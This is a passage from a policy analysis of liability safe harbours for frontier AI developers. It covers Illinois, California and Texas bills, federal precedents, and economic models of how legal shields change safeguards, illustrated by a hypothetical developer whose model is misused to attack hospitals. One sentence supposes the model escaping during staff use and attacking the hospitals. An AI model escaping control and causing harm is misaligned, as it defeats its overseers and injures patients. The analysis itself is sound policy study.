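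The conditions for protection were weak. The protocol had to explain whether the developer would use outside testers, so Larkfield could comply by stating that it would not. It had to summarise actions the developer "may take" when a model reached a risk threshold, but the developer did not have to promise to take them. The developer had to follow the protocol only before release, so Larkfield would have kept its protection despite failing to repeat its tests after an update. The developer could also redact trade secrets, even those that concerned safety, without giving reasons.

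Under SB 3444, a developer with a protocol broadly like the one in the bill would also count as compliant if it took one of two steps. It could agree to be bound by the requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for the code of practice, or it could sign an agreement letting a federal agency study its models, assess risks such as cyberattacks, and publish information about evaluations of models already on sale. CAISI's voluntary agreements might have qualified if they let the agency publish enough.

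The EU clause would have given developers more protection than they have in the EU. Signing the code is no defence to a damages claim there, but in Illinois it would have blocked any claim over a critical harm unless there was proof that the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Protection under the federal clause, like that in OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California, depended on whether the developer had signed an agreement, not on what the agency found. The developer would have had to certify to the attorney general that its agreement qualified. A false certificate would have violated the Act, but the bill set no penalty for one.

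The shortcut also contains a drafting mistake. A developer that used it would count as having complied with "subsection (a)", which includes the rule against recklessness as well as the publishing requirements. Read literally, the clause might protect a reckless developer that had signed the right agreement. A judge would probably reject that reading, but the drafter could have prevented the argument by referring only to the publishing requirements.

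The Act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. The bill did not specify what would happen to a lawsuit over an attack that took place before then, and such gaps take years to resolve in court.

### OpenAI's support for the shield and its retreat

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it in April. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like this reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Quartz, 2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the company against inconsistent state requirements.

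Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when its activity is highly dangerous. She thought proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard.

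In May OpenAI changed course. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it moved towards common national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbour as an endorsement.

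That explanation is hard to accept. Developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the shield, so without it the bill would have had very little left to support. Cunningham had described the bill as an OpenAI initiative, and the company had asked the White House for liability protection a year earlier. But OpenAI had also long wanted states to accept compliance with federal and European rules, and it may have cared more about that clause. It later publicly gave up the shield and endorsed a stronger bill.

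Anthropic also supported SB 315, the stronger bill, which became the Illinois audit law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's other main requirements are a published framework on ten topics, reports before releasing new or modified models, and reports of critical incidents. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's assignments committee on May 22, which is the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

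Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Larkfield families therefore could not sue for a breach of the Act. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because SB 315 gives Larkfield no shield like the one in SB 3444.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball would ask more of developers than SB 3444 did. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could voluntarily join one, accept yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models.

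Larkfield was careless but not grossly negligent, a term courts generally reserve for an extreme departure from reasonable care. If it held a certificate, it would therefore owe the 120 families nothing. But the families would have a strong reason to allege gross negligence, and Larkfield might spend years in court disputing it, so a certificate would give Larkfield less certainty than the word "immunity" suggests.

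Ball's proposal keeps some liability. If the model escaped while Larkfield's own staff were using it and attacked the hospitals, the families could sue, because no customer had misused it. Larkfield would also have to obey statutes such as consumer protection law. Ball suggests that the immunity could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. Above it, the developer might get only a presumption that it took care, or no protection at all. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the Larkfield families could sue under either version. SB 3444 did the reverse, since its immunity began at 100 victims.

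To stop developers from choosing the most lenient private body, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence. Every developer the body had certified would then lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. That gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax body. But officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. A short grace period for innocent developers to find another body would make the power easier to use.

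### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's plan but gave developers even more protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyses the March 2025 version, describes a complete defence for anyone sued over injuries or property damage from a certified model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The attorney general would choose the private certifying bodies, which would have to reapply every three years.

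Under this version, the Larkfield families would lose if the model had a certificate on the day of the attack. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's status for several reasons, including significant harm caused by a model it had certified. But revocation would not help the families, because the certificate was valid when the patients died.

In a similar example from the committee, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the developer or the company. Protecting the company is especially hard to defend, since it knew about the danger and had not earned the certificate.

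The committee also reported a conflict of interest. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies and thought that only a handful of organisations were qualified. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. A legislature should be wary when a group helps write the rules for a market it wants to enter, although neither fact proves that the idea is bad.

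In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption for developers only. Victims could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The Larkfield families could probably do so by showing that the company had skipped its tests after the update. Their case, which they were certain to lose under the complete defence, would then have been much like an ordinary negligence suit.

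Lawmakers then dropped the presumption as well. By July 2026 the bill mainly proposed a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final version omits the commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments.

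A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an auditor's adherence to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the result, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Larkfield could tell the jury about its audit, and the families could answer that the auditor had never seen the updated model. If the jury sided with the families, Larkfield would still have to pay.

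This is close to the ordinary rule on compliance. It is a small reward for an expensive audit, which may be why a developer would want more.

### The Texas defence for firms that find their own violations

The Texas law rewards companies that look for problems. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) records that the state enacted it in June 2025, and the attorney general enforces it. The law prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage people to commit crimes. The Texas Legislature (2025) set the law to take effect in January 2026 and barred cities from adopting their own rules on the use of AI.

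A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through user feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following state guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* adds that a company is not responsible when someone else uses its AI in a prohibited way. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

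None of this would stop the Larkfield families from suing for negligence under ordinary tort law, because the defence applies only to the state's lawsuits under this law. The attorney general probably couldn't win penalties from Larkfield, because it never intended anyone to commit a crime.

The idea is still useful for a safe harbour against private claims, because a company that expects punishment for whatever its testers find may test less. But a drafter who borrows the defence should make it depend on fixing the problem. If Larkfield's red team had found the broken safeguard in March and the company had left it broken until the attack in June, the discovery should count against Larkfield.

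### Two older federal laws

After the September 11 attacks, companies worried that lawsuits could ruin them if terrorists got past a scanner or alarm they had sold. The SAFETY Act lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for liability protection. The department examines the product and sets the amount of insurance its seller must carry. After an act of terrorism, victims cannot recover more than that amount from the seller, and they cannot seek punitive damages.

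A general-purpose model would not normally qualify, because the Act covers technology for preventing terrorism or limiting its effects. The secretary of homeland security would also have to determine that the attack on the hospitals was an act of terrorism. But suppose a legislature copied the Act for AI and officials required Larkfield to carry $300 million in insurance. The families' claims add up to $1.2 billion, so each family that proved its case would get about $2.5 million instead of $10 million. Larkfield's insurer would pay the $300 million, and the families would bear the other $900 million.

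The Act also offers a stronger certificate for products that pass a further safety review. Victims can then overcome the seller's defence only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when applying to the department. If the same rule applied to AI developers, the Larkfield families would get nothing even though the company had been careless with its model, because it had been honest with officials.

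Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, sued more than a thousand victims, seeking a ruling that the Act protected it because its security contractor held a certificate. MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, so no court decided the question. A company that relies on an untested safe harbour may still have to pay.

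The Price-Anderson Act also caps damages, but it makes the nuclear industry provide much more money. Each large nuclear plant carries $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers add up to about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation above that amount but has not guaranteed it.

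In the most serious accidents, operators also give up the right to argue that they were not at fault. Victims must still show that the accident caused their injuries, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

Suppose a similar law covered Larkfield and five other frontier developers. Larkfield's insurer would pay the first $500 million of the families' claims, and the six companies would each pay about $117 million to cover the remaining $700 million. The families would be paid in full without having to find out what had gone wrong inside Larkfield, and Larkfield would probably survive.

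The nuclear industry's shared insurance pool would be much better for the families than the other protections, but it would be hard to copy exactly. More than 90 commercial reactors share the cost in the United States, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a $50 billion disaster could exhaust their pool. Nuclear operators also need a federal licence and accept constant inspection. Without similar requirements, an AI developer might join the pool with weak safeguards and leave its rivals to pay for the resulting harm. The industry-wide layer of nuclear cover has also never had to pay out, since private insurance covered the roughly $71 million in claims from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

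### The case for conditional protection

Ball starts from the idea that AI will be a foundation for much of the economy, like electricity or the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the criminal made a phone call. Ball thinks almost any misuse of AI might count as foreseeable, because people use intelligence for nearly everything. A developer could then owe damages for a large share of the crimes people commit with computers.

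Lawsuits are also a slow and unpredictable way to write safety standards. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so judges produce few precedents, and different juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Lawyers tend to pursue whichever company has the most money, even if another was more at fault. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that certification would be more predictable and would reward companies for acting early.

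Trading liability protection for audits looks best when victims would have struggled to win in court anyway. The Larkfield families may never learn about the skipped tests, and they might fail to prove that the tests would have prevented the attack. If every frontier developer agreed to a demanding annual audit in exchange for protection from such uncertain claims, the public might gain more than the families lose.

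Ball's comparison with the phone company is weaker. A phone company can't usually tell whether a caller is planning a fraud, and it doesn't help write the script. Larkfield can train its model to refuse to help with an attack and monitor accounts for suspicious requests. It was negligent because it failed to check a safeguard it had chosen to build.

Ball also points out that victims receive only about half of the money that tort cases pay out, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. But this comparison supports a compensation fund more than it supports immunity, because the vaccine programme pays injured people. Ball's safe harbour would leave the Larkfield families with nothing unless someone created a fund for them.

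### Objections from both sides

Industry groups and consumer advocates both opposed the 2025 version of SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. Many companies may not seek a safe harbour if they can't be sure of qualifying for it. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies and worried that the new certifiers would exclude people from industry.

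The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that courts could already give a good certificate the weight it deserved. A developer could use strong standards to show that it had taken care, they said, but injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of weak ones. This is a good argument against immunity, though it doesn't address the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

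A coalition of technology and children's groups objected to giving such power to private bodies. It gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would be immune even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw its certificate because the developer broke the certifier's rules. The legislature could fix this by suspending protection for new injuries as soon as a certifier gives formal notice of a serious breach. The coalition also complained that the attorney general would have to appoint at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

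The Judiciary Committee raised the more basic objection that immunity makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause, and it worried that developers would do only the minimum needed for a certificate. It noted that each certifier would assess its own independence and report the result to the attorney general. Certifiers would also be tempted, like other auditors, to please the clients who pay them.

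### The opposite proposal

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers liable for catastrophes even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

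The Larkfield families would not have to prove that the company had been careless, but they would still have to show that its model had caused the deaths. Larkfield would argue that the criminal had caused them. If the families won, Larkfield would owe the full $1.2 billion. If Larkfield had built its model on another frontier developer's model, the families could collect the whole sum from either company. Larkfield could not use its contracts to shift liability to the hospitals or to a small firm that had resold the model.

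The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove their case because a few companies hold the evidence about training and safety decisions. This is convincing in the Larkfield case, where evidence of a single skipped test might be buried among thousands of internal records. Under strict liability, the families wouldn't have to find it.

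But the model bill does not require developers to carry insurance. If Larkfield had only $400 million, the families would be awarded $1.2 billion but receive only a third of it. The bill also makes a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving models that other people derive from it. Few small companies could survive such a claim. Several clauses also refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines, so the first defendant would surely dispute its meaning.

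Faegre Drinker describes a 2025 federal bill that would also make suing easier, by classifying AI systems as products and letting individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers and deployers. Unlike the model bill, it would not be limited to catastrophes.

### Terms a legislature could defend

A legislature could choose a middle course between immunity and unlimited liability by capping damages for developers that pass a real audit, carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Victims would be paid promptly without having to prove carelessness, and the developer would know the most it could lose. Larkfield would give up its best courtroom arguments in return for that certainty.

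The cap should be high enough to cover a disaster like the one at the hospitals, with a public promise about larger losses. A developer should lose the cap if it was reckless, misled its auditor or ignored a serious warning. The cap should cover only the version of the model that the auditor examined, plus minor updates that the developer has tested. Larkfield never tested its update, so it would lose the cap, but the insurance and the fund should still pay the families first and then recover the money from Larkfield, so that the families don't lose compensation because of Larkfield's breach.

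The law should also state which rules apply to an accident that happens before a certificate ends but comes to court afterwards. The date of the injury is the clearest test, although an attacker might steal data in May and use it to kill someone in August. In such a case, the statute could use the date of the developer's mistake. The whole arrangement should expire after perhaps five years unless the legislature renews it, because nobody yet knows how often frontier models will cause large losses or what insurers will charge to cover them.

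## Working out how legal protection changes a developer's care

Legal protection changes what a developer pays after an accident, so it may also change what the developer spends to prevent one. The usual worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. But a developer might take more care if it can get the protection only by having good safeguards. The effect depends on what the developer must do to qualify and how much it could lose without protection.

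### Three levels of safeguards

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, is about to release a model that criminals could use in an attack on hospitals. The attack would cost $10 billion. Larkfield can choose between no safeguards, basic safeguards and full safeguards.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Chance of the attack | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
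| Basic | $15 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $65 million |
| Full | $50 million | 0.1% | $10 million | $60 million |

Expected harm is the $10 billion multiplied by the chance of the attack. Full safeguards are best for society because they cost $35 million more than basic ones and prevent another $40 million of expected harm.

If Larkfield has $10 billion in assets and must pay for all the harm, whether or not it was careless, its costs are the same as society's. It therefore chooses full safeguards.

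Now suppose a legislature gives immunity to any developer with basic safeguards. Larkfield would owe nothing after an attack whether it spent $15 million on basic safeguards or $50 million on stronger ones, so it chooses the basic ones, and the attack becomes five times as likely. Society's total cost rises by only $5 million, but Larkfield saves $45 million, and the victims, who would have been fully compensated without immunity, now bear $50 million of expected harm.

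If the legislature had required full safeguards instead, Larkfield would have kept them. The shield would have saved it $10 million in expected damages and moved that loss to the victims without making anyone safer, because a company that can pay for all the harm it might cause doesn't need a shield to make it careful.

### Harm larger than a firm's assets

Many companies could cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, so it spends too little on preventing the largest accidents.

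The table below gives Larkfield's own expected cost at three levels of wealth. This is the cost of its safeguards plus the damages it expects to pay, which can't exceed its assets. For example, with $8 billion in assets and basic safeguards, Larkfield spends $15 million and has a 0.5% chance of losing $8 billion, which adds $40 million.

| Larkfield's assets | No safeguards | Basic | Full | Its choice |
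|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $65 million | $60 million | Full |
| $8 billion | $80 million | $55 million | $58 million | Basic |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $35 million | $54 million | Basic |

With $8 billion, Larkfield chooses basic safeguards because it ignores the last $2 billion of harm. If full safeguards earn it a liability shield, it chooses those instead, because they cost $50 million with no damages to pay, which is less than the $55 million it expects to spend with basic ones. The attack becomes a fifth as likely, and society's total cost falls from $65 million to $60 million.

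The victims' expected unpaid losses are $10 million with or without the shield. Without it, they face a 0.5% chance of an attack that leaves $2 billion unpaid. With it, they face a 0.1% chance of an attack that leaves the whole $10 billion unpaid. The shield makes attacks rarer, but the victims of any attack that does happen get nothing from Larkfield. That is a strong reason to add a compensation fund even when the shield improves safety.

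Larkfield, with only $4 billion, does not seek the same legal protection because earning it would cost $50 million, while basic safeguards and the risk of bankruptcy together cost $35 million. The poorest firms are therefore the least likely to adopt expensive safeguards in return for protection.

A shield earned by full safeguards raises care only if Larkfield has between $7 billion and $8.75 billion. A richer firm would install full safeguards anyway, and a poorer one would still find basic safeguards cheaper. A shield earned by basic safeguards raises care only if Larkfield has between $1.5 billion and $3 billion, since without it the firm would install nothing. That shield also lowers the care of any firm with more than $8.75 billion. A legislature that offers the same shield to every developer may therefore make large developers less careful while making small ones more so.

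A frontier developer's assets are also hard to measure. Much of its value may come from investors' expectations of future earnings, and an attack on hospitals could wipe out those expectations before any court ordered payment. A company that investors value at $100 billion might have far less than that to pay the victims.

### The decision to release

Shavell distinguishes taking care in an activity from deciding whether to undertake it. Because a utility with $100 million would bear so little of any larger loss, it might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A developer faces the same temptation when it decides whether to release a model.

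Suppose Larkfield has $8 billion and the release would bring it $52 million and benefit no one else. The release would cost society at least $60 million even with full safeguards, so Larkfield should not release the model. Without a shield it wouldn't, because its own cost would be $55 million. With a shield earned by full safeguards, its cost falls to $50 million and it releases the model. The shield makes Larkfield more careful, but it also leads Larkfield to release a model that does society more harm than good.

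The shield could also lead to a useful release that fear of liability would otherwise prevent. For example, if the model also helped doctors in ways that Larkfield couldn't charge for, the release might be worth $200 million to society but only $52 million to Larkfield. An official weighing a shield therefore needs to estimate the model's benefits as well as the cost of an attack.

### What the sums leave out

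The example leaves out reputation, which could restrain a developer that has no damages to pay. Suppose Larkfield has $10 billion and has earned immunity with basic safeguards. It would choose full safeguards only if it expected to lose more than $8.75 billion of business after an attack. A loss that large is possible for a large company, but a shield's designers should not count on it. Reputation also adds little incentive for a company that an attack would bankrupt anyway, because it would already lose its future business in the bankruptcy.

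Requiring insurance can lead a poor firm to take as much care as a rich one. Suppose the law requires Larkfield to insure the full $10 billion, although it has only $4 billion. If the insurer can check the safeguards, it might charge $50 million with basic safeguards and $10 million with full ones. Including the cost of the safeguards, Larkfield would pay $65 million with basic safeguards and $60 million with full ones, so it would choose full ones. Shavell shows that such a requirement leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how much care they take.

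If the insurer can't see how careful Larkfield is, the requirement makes an attack more likely. Larkfield pays the same premium whatever it does, so it installs nothing and the chance of an attack rises to 1%, twice what it was without insurance. An insurer can easily confirm that a company has bought a monitoring system but may struggle to tell whether staff act on the alerts.

Larkfield is also unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily, because 60% of the premium would pay for losses above its $4 billion in assets, which it would never have to bear. A law could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep useful firms out of an activity. With full safeguards, Larkfield's expected harm is only $10 million, which a $4 billion company can easily afford.

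A well-designed shield can fail if verification is imperfect. Suppose an auditor sometimes certifies basic safeguards as full ones, and a firm that fails the audit releases its model anyway without protection. With $8 billion, Larkfield will choose basic safeguards if the auditor makes this mistake more than 12.5% of the time. With $10 billion, the threshold is 30%, and above it the shield lowers care, because Larkfield would have installed full safeguards without the shield. The private auditors in Gujarat passed most of the plants that exceeded the pollution limit, so an error rate that high is quite possible.

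The example also assumes that Larkfield pays whether or not it was careless. In most American cases, the victims would have to prove negligence. If courts never made mistakes and always required full safeguards, Larkfield could avoid all damages by installing them. It would then have the same incentive as under the shield, and a firm with $8 billion would choose full safeguards without any new law. Shavell finds more generally that a negligence rule gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because they owe nothing if they take proper care.

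Real courts are less reliable, especially when victims can't identify the model that an attacker used. Suppose Larkfield has $10 billion and expects victims to win only 60% of the time if it has basic safeguards. Its expected damages fall from $50 million to $30 million, which makes basic safeguards cheaper overall than full ones. Shielding developers with full safeguards from liability wouldn't change Larkfield's choice, because it would still expect to escape many of the claims with basic ones.

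### Uncertain standards and minimum rules

A developer may also be unsure how much care a court will demand. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that this uncertainty can make negligence law inefficient and that a safety rule set in advance can correct this. In an earlier draft, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) distinguish two ways that extra care saves a firm money, by reducing the expected harm and by making a court less likely to find the firm negligent.

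If Larkfield has almost no idea what a jury will demand, one more round of testing hardly changes its chance of losing in court, so it may test too little. It may test more than society needs if it knows the standard almost exactly, because one more round may be enough to meet that standard safely. Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as a technology with a very uncertain standard and car accidents as a familiar harm. Frontier AI is much more like genetic engineering, since courts have decided so few cases about it.

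A mandatory minimum raises care in both situations, which helps if firms were taking too little care and makes things worse if they were already taking too much. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when a minimum is useful, it should normally be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit will push firms above the minimum. The proof depends on how the firm revises its guess about the court's standard after the rule appears. In a comment on the 1990 article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add what they call a mild extra premise to complete the argument.

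Kolstad and colleagues leave out bankruptcy, but Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) includes it among four factors that decide how much to rely on lawsuits or rules. The others are who knows more about the risk, whether injured people are likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run. Lawsuits have an advantage when the firm knows its own risks best, and they cost little when accidents are rare. The case for rules is stronger when firms can't pay or are unlikely to be sued.

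Larkfield knows its model better than any official does, which favors liability. But it may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims may never trace an attack to it, which favors regulation. This mixture suggests using both for frontier AI, and *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than relying on one.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives an example in which firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell which are the most dangerous. If the regulator relied on a rule alone, it should make every firm spend $86.12 on safety. If the firms also face a 90% chance of a lawsuit after an accident, and each has $80,000 to pay damages, the best requirement drops to $70. It affects only firms that could cause less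 than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of lawsuits leads the others to spend more than $70.

If a legislature made compliance with the $70 rule a complete defence, the more dangerous firms would have no financial reason to spend more than $70. The regulator set the minimum low because it expected the threat of lawsuits to make those firms spend more, and the defence would remove that threat. The rule therefore needs to be stricter if compliance brings immunity than if firms can still be sued.

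Lawsuits don't always add much to safety. When the firms in Shavell's model have only $60,000 and face a 50% chance of a suit, the best rule is again $86.12, and fear of lawsuits doesn't lead any firm to exceed it. In that case, removing weak liability would do little harm to safety, though victims would lose compensation.

### When medical approval limits lawsuits

The United States has tried several versions of this bargain in medicine. A maker of high-risk medical devices must usually persuade the FDA that its product is safe and effective before selling it. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure limit on its label, and it burst. Riegel sued, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that FDA approval blocked claims challenging the device's design and warnings.

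The court relied on a 1976 law that stops states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, and it treated a jury's finding of negligence as such a requirement. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking a state rule that matches the FDA's requirements.

The FDA's review was also demanding, and the court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind. Manufacturers of many lower-risk devices instead get clearance by showing that the device is similar to one already on sale, a review that took about 20 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had refused to let that lighter review block a patient's claims. Together, the two rulings gave manufacturers much more protection for passing a thorough review than for passing a quick one.

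The Supreme Court ruled differently for drug companies in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an anti-nausea drug reached an artery during an injection. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not forbid that method of injection. The Court ruled 6–3 that Levine could sue because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

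The device statute has a clause that overrides state requirements, but the drug statute has no such clause for prescription drugs. The court also held that a drug company remains responsible for its label after approval. If, after a government test, Larkfield learned of a new way to misuse its model, the same reasoning would favour requiring it to act on that knowledge instead of relying on the test.

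In 1995 Michigan gave drug companies more protection than federal law did by barring most product liability claims over drugs that had FDA approval and an approved label. A Michigan patient hurt by the painkiller Vioxx generally couldn't sue its maker, Merck, although a patient in Ohio could.

The Michigan law had an exception for companies that withheld information from the FDA or misled it, but courts disagreed about who could decide that a company had done so. One federal appeals court held that patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another let patients prove the fraud in court, and the Supreme Court split four to four on the question in 2008. A drafter who wants an AI developer to lose its liability protection for deceiving officials should therefore state whether a jury can decide that the developer deceived them.

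Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023. Its experience is better evidence about compensation than about care. Michigan has about 3% of the American population, and drug companies sell the same products nationwide, so immunity there would barely change what a company expected to pay in damages. Michigan residents lost their claims, while the immunity had very little effect on drug safety.

### What protection did to safety and innovation

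*Riegel* gave researchers a better test because it changed the law for the whole country at once. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared device approvals before and after the ruling. Approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, as one would expect if manufacturers had been holding back products that might lead to lawsuits. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to them.

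The study is good evidence that companies respond to legal protection. It supports the concern that such protection can change which products companies release, as well as how carefully they build them. It doesn't settle whether the companies' response was harmful, since a risky heart device may save more people than it injures.

Removing legal protection can also change behaviour. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device into less strict classes. Class III is the strictest, Class II usually requires clearance based on similarity to an existing product, and Class I requires little more than registration. Rogers argues that a move from Class II to Class I in the 1990s ended both the FDA's review and the legal protection that came with it.

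Rogers compared the affected devices with several control groups, including devices with similar earlier records of injury and innovation. After the move to Class I, yearly hospitalisations fell by 93% to 97% relative to the control groups, and deaths fell by 49% to 69%. The share of patents that emphasised safety doubled. These effects are very large, but deaths were already rare, at about 0.3 a year for each type of device.

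Rogers's preferred explanation is that manufacturers only had to pass a weak review to gain legal protection, and once they lost it, fear of lawsuits gave them a reason to do more. This resembles the shield earned by basic safeguards. Safety improved most at larger firms, which fits Shavell's argument that firms with more to lose respond more strongly to liability. A later group of devices had no legal protection before the FDA deregulated them, and their safety did not change noticeably.

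This evidence suggests but doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the improvement. The review and the protection ended together, and larger firms may differ from smaller ones in other ways. The timing also weakens the causal argument, because the main move to Class I came in 1998, two years after *Lohr* had already weakened the protection for devices that passed the lighter review. Rogers also relies on reports of injuries, which can fall because people report less.

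Moving devices from Class III to Class II, by contrast, raised patents and new device submissions by about 200%, with no statistically significant change in safety. Rogers had only 13 such changes to study, and some estimates pointed to more hospitalisations, so the study could have missed a real increase. The FDA also chose devices with good safety records, so the results are a poor guide to deregulating something new and dangerous.

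Liability can also suppress useful products. In 1990 Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Several large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that this rise in liability risk led to a large drop in innovation in medical implants but no significant change in the suppliers' own patenting of polymers.

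DuPont's material was a tiny part of its business, so it had little to gain by staying in a market where it could face huge claims. Companies that rent computing power to AI developers could make the same calculation if victims of a bankrupt developer sued them. In 1998, Congress responded to the implant shortage by protecting suppliers of materials while leaving patients free to sue the manufacturers. Under this narrower protection, the companies that designed the implants and knew the most about their risks still had an incentive to take care.

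Rogers's findings are compatible with those of Galasso and Luo. The device makers that Rogers studied faced more liability but no longer had to pay for clearance, which cost $24 million on average. The implant suppliers that Galasso and Luo studied faced more liability and got nothing in return. Rogers also cites a 2010 study by Philipson and colleagues that found regulation and lawsuits together less efficient than regulation alone. The evidence from medicine therefore doesn't support a general rule that lawsuits improve on official review. Whether they do may depend on how good the review is.

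### Where AI differs from medicine

A drug company can test a drug by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others, then counting how many in each group recover or fall ill. Regulators and companies have used this method for decades and largely agree on what counts as a good result. AI testing has no equally settled method. If testers can't reliably tell full safeguards from basic ones, liability protection for passing their tests may work like protection that requires only basic safeguards.

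The FDA can also keep a new drug or high-risk device off the market by refusing approval, so its approval shows that the company met a standard it could have failed. CAISI can't stop a release, so giving a developer liability protection just for taking part in its tests would be like giving a drug company immunity for applying for approval.

After the FDA approves a high-risk medical device, the maker must report deaths and serious injuries, and it generally needs the agency's permission before making a change that affects safety. The FDA can withdraw its approval if the device proves unsafe. No official approves Larkfield's updates, so if its liability protection still applied after an update, Larkfield could earn that protection with full safeguards in January and save money by weakening them in February.

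## Recognising and preventing the misuse of official approval

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could weaken its safeguards in February and still truthfully tell customers that the government tested them in January. Expecting such regulatory cover can distort the release decision, because managers who think they will have a defence have less reason to look for problems. A firm can get this cover without lying, so outsiders have to look for signs other than false statements.

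### How a developer gets the answer it wants

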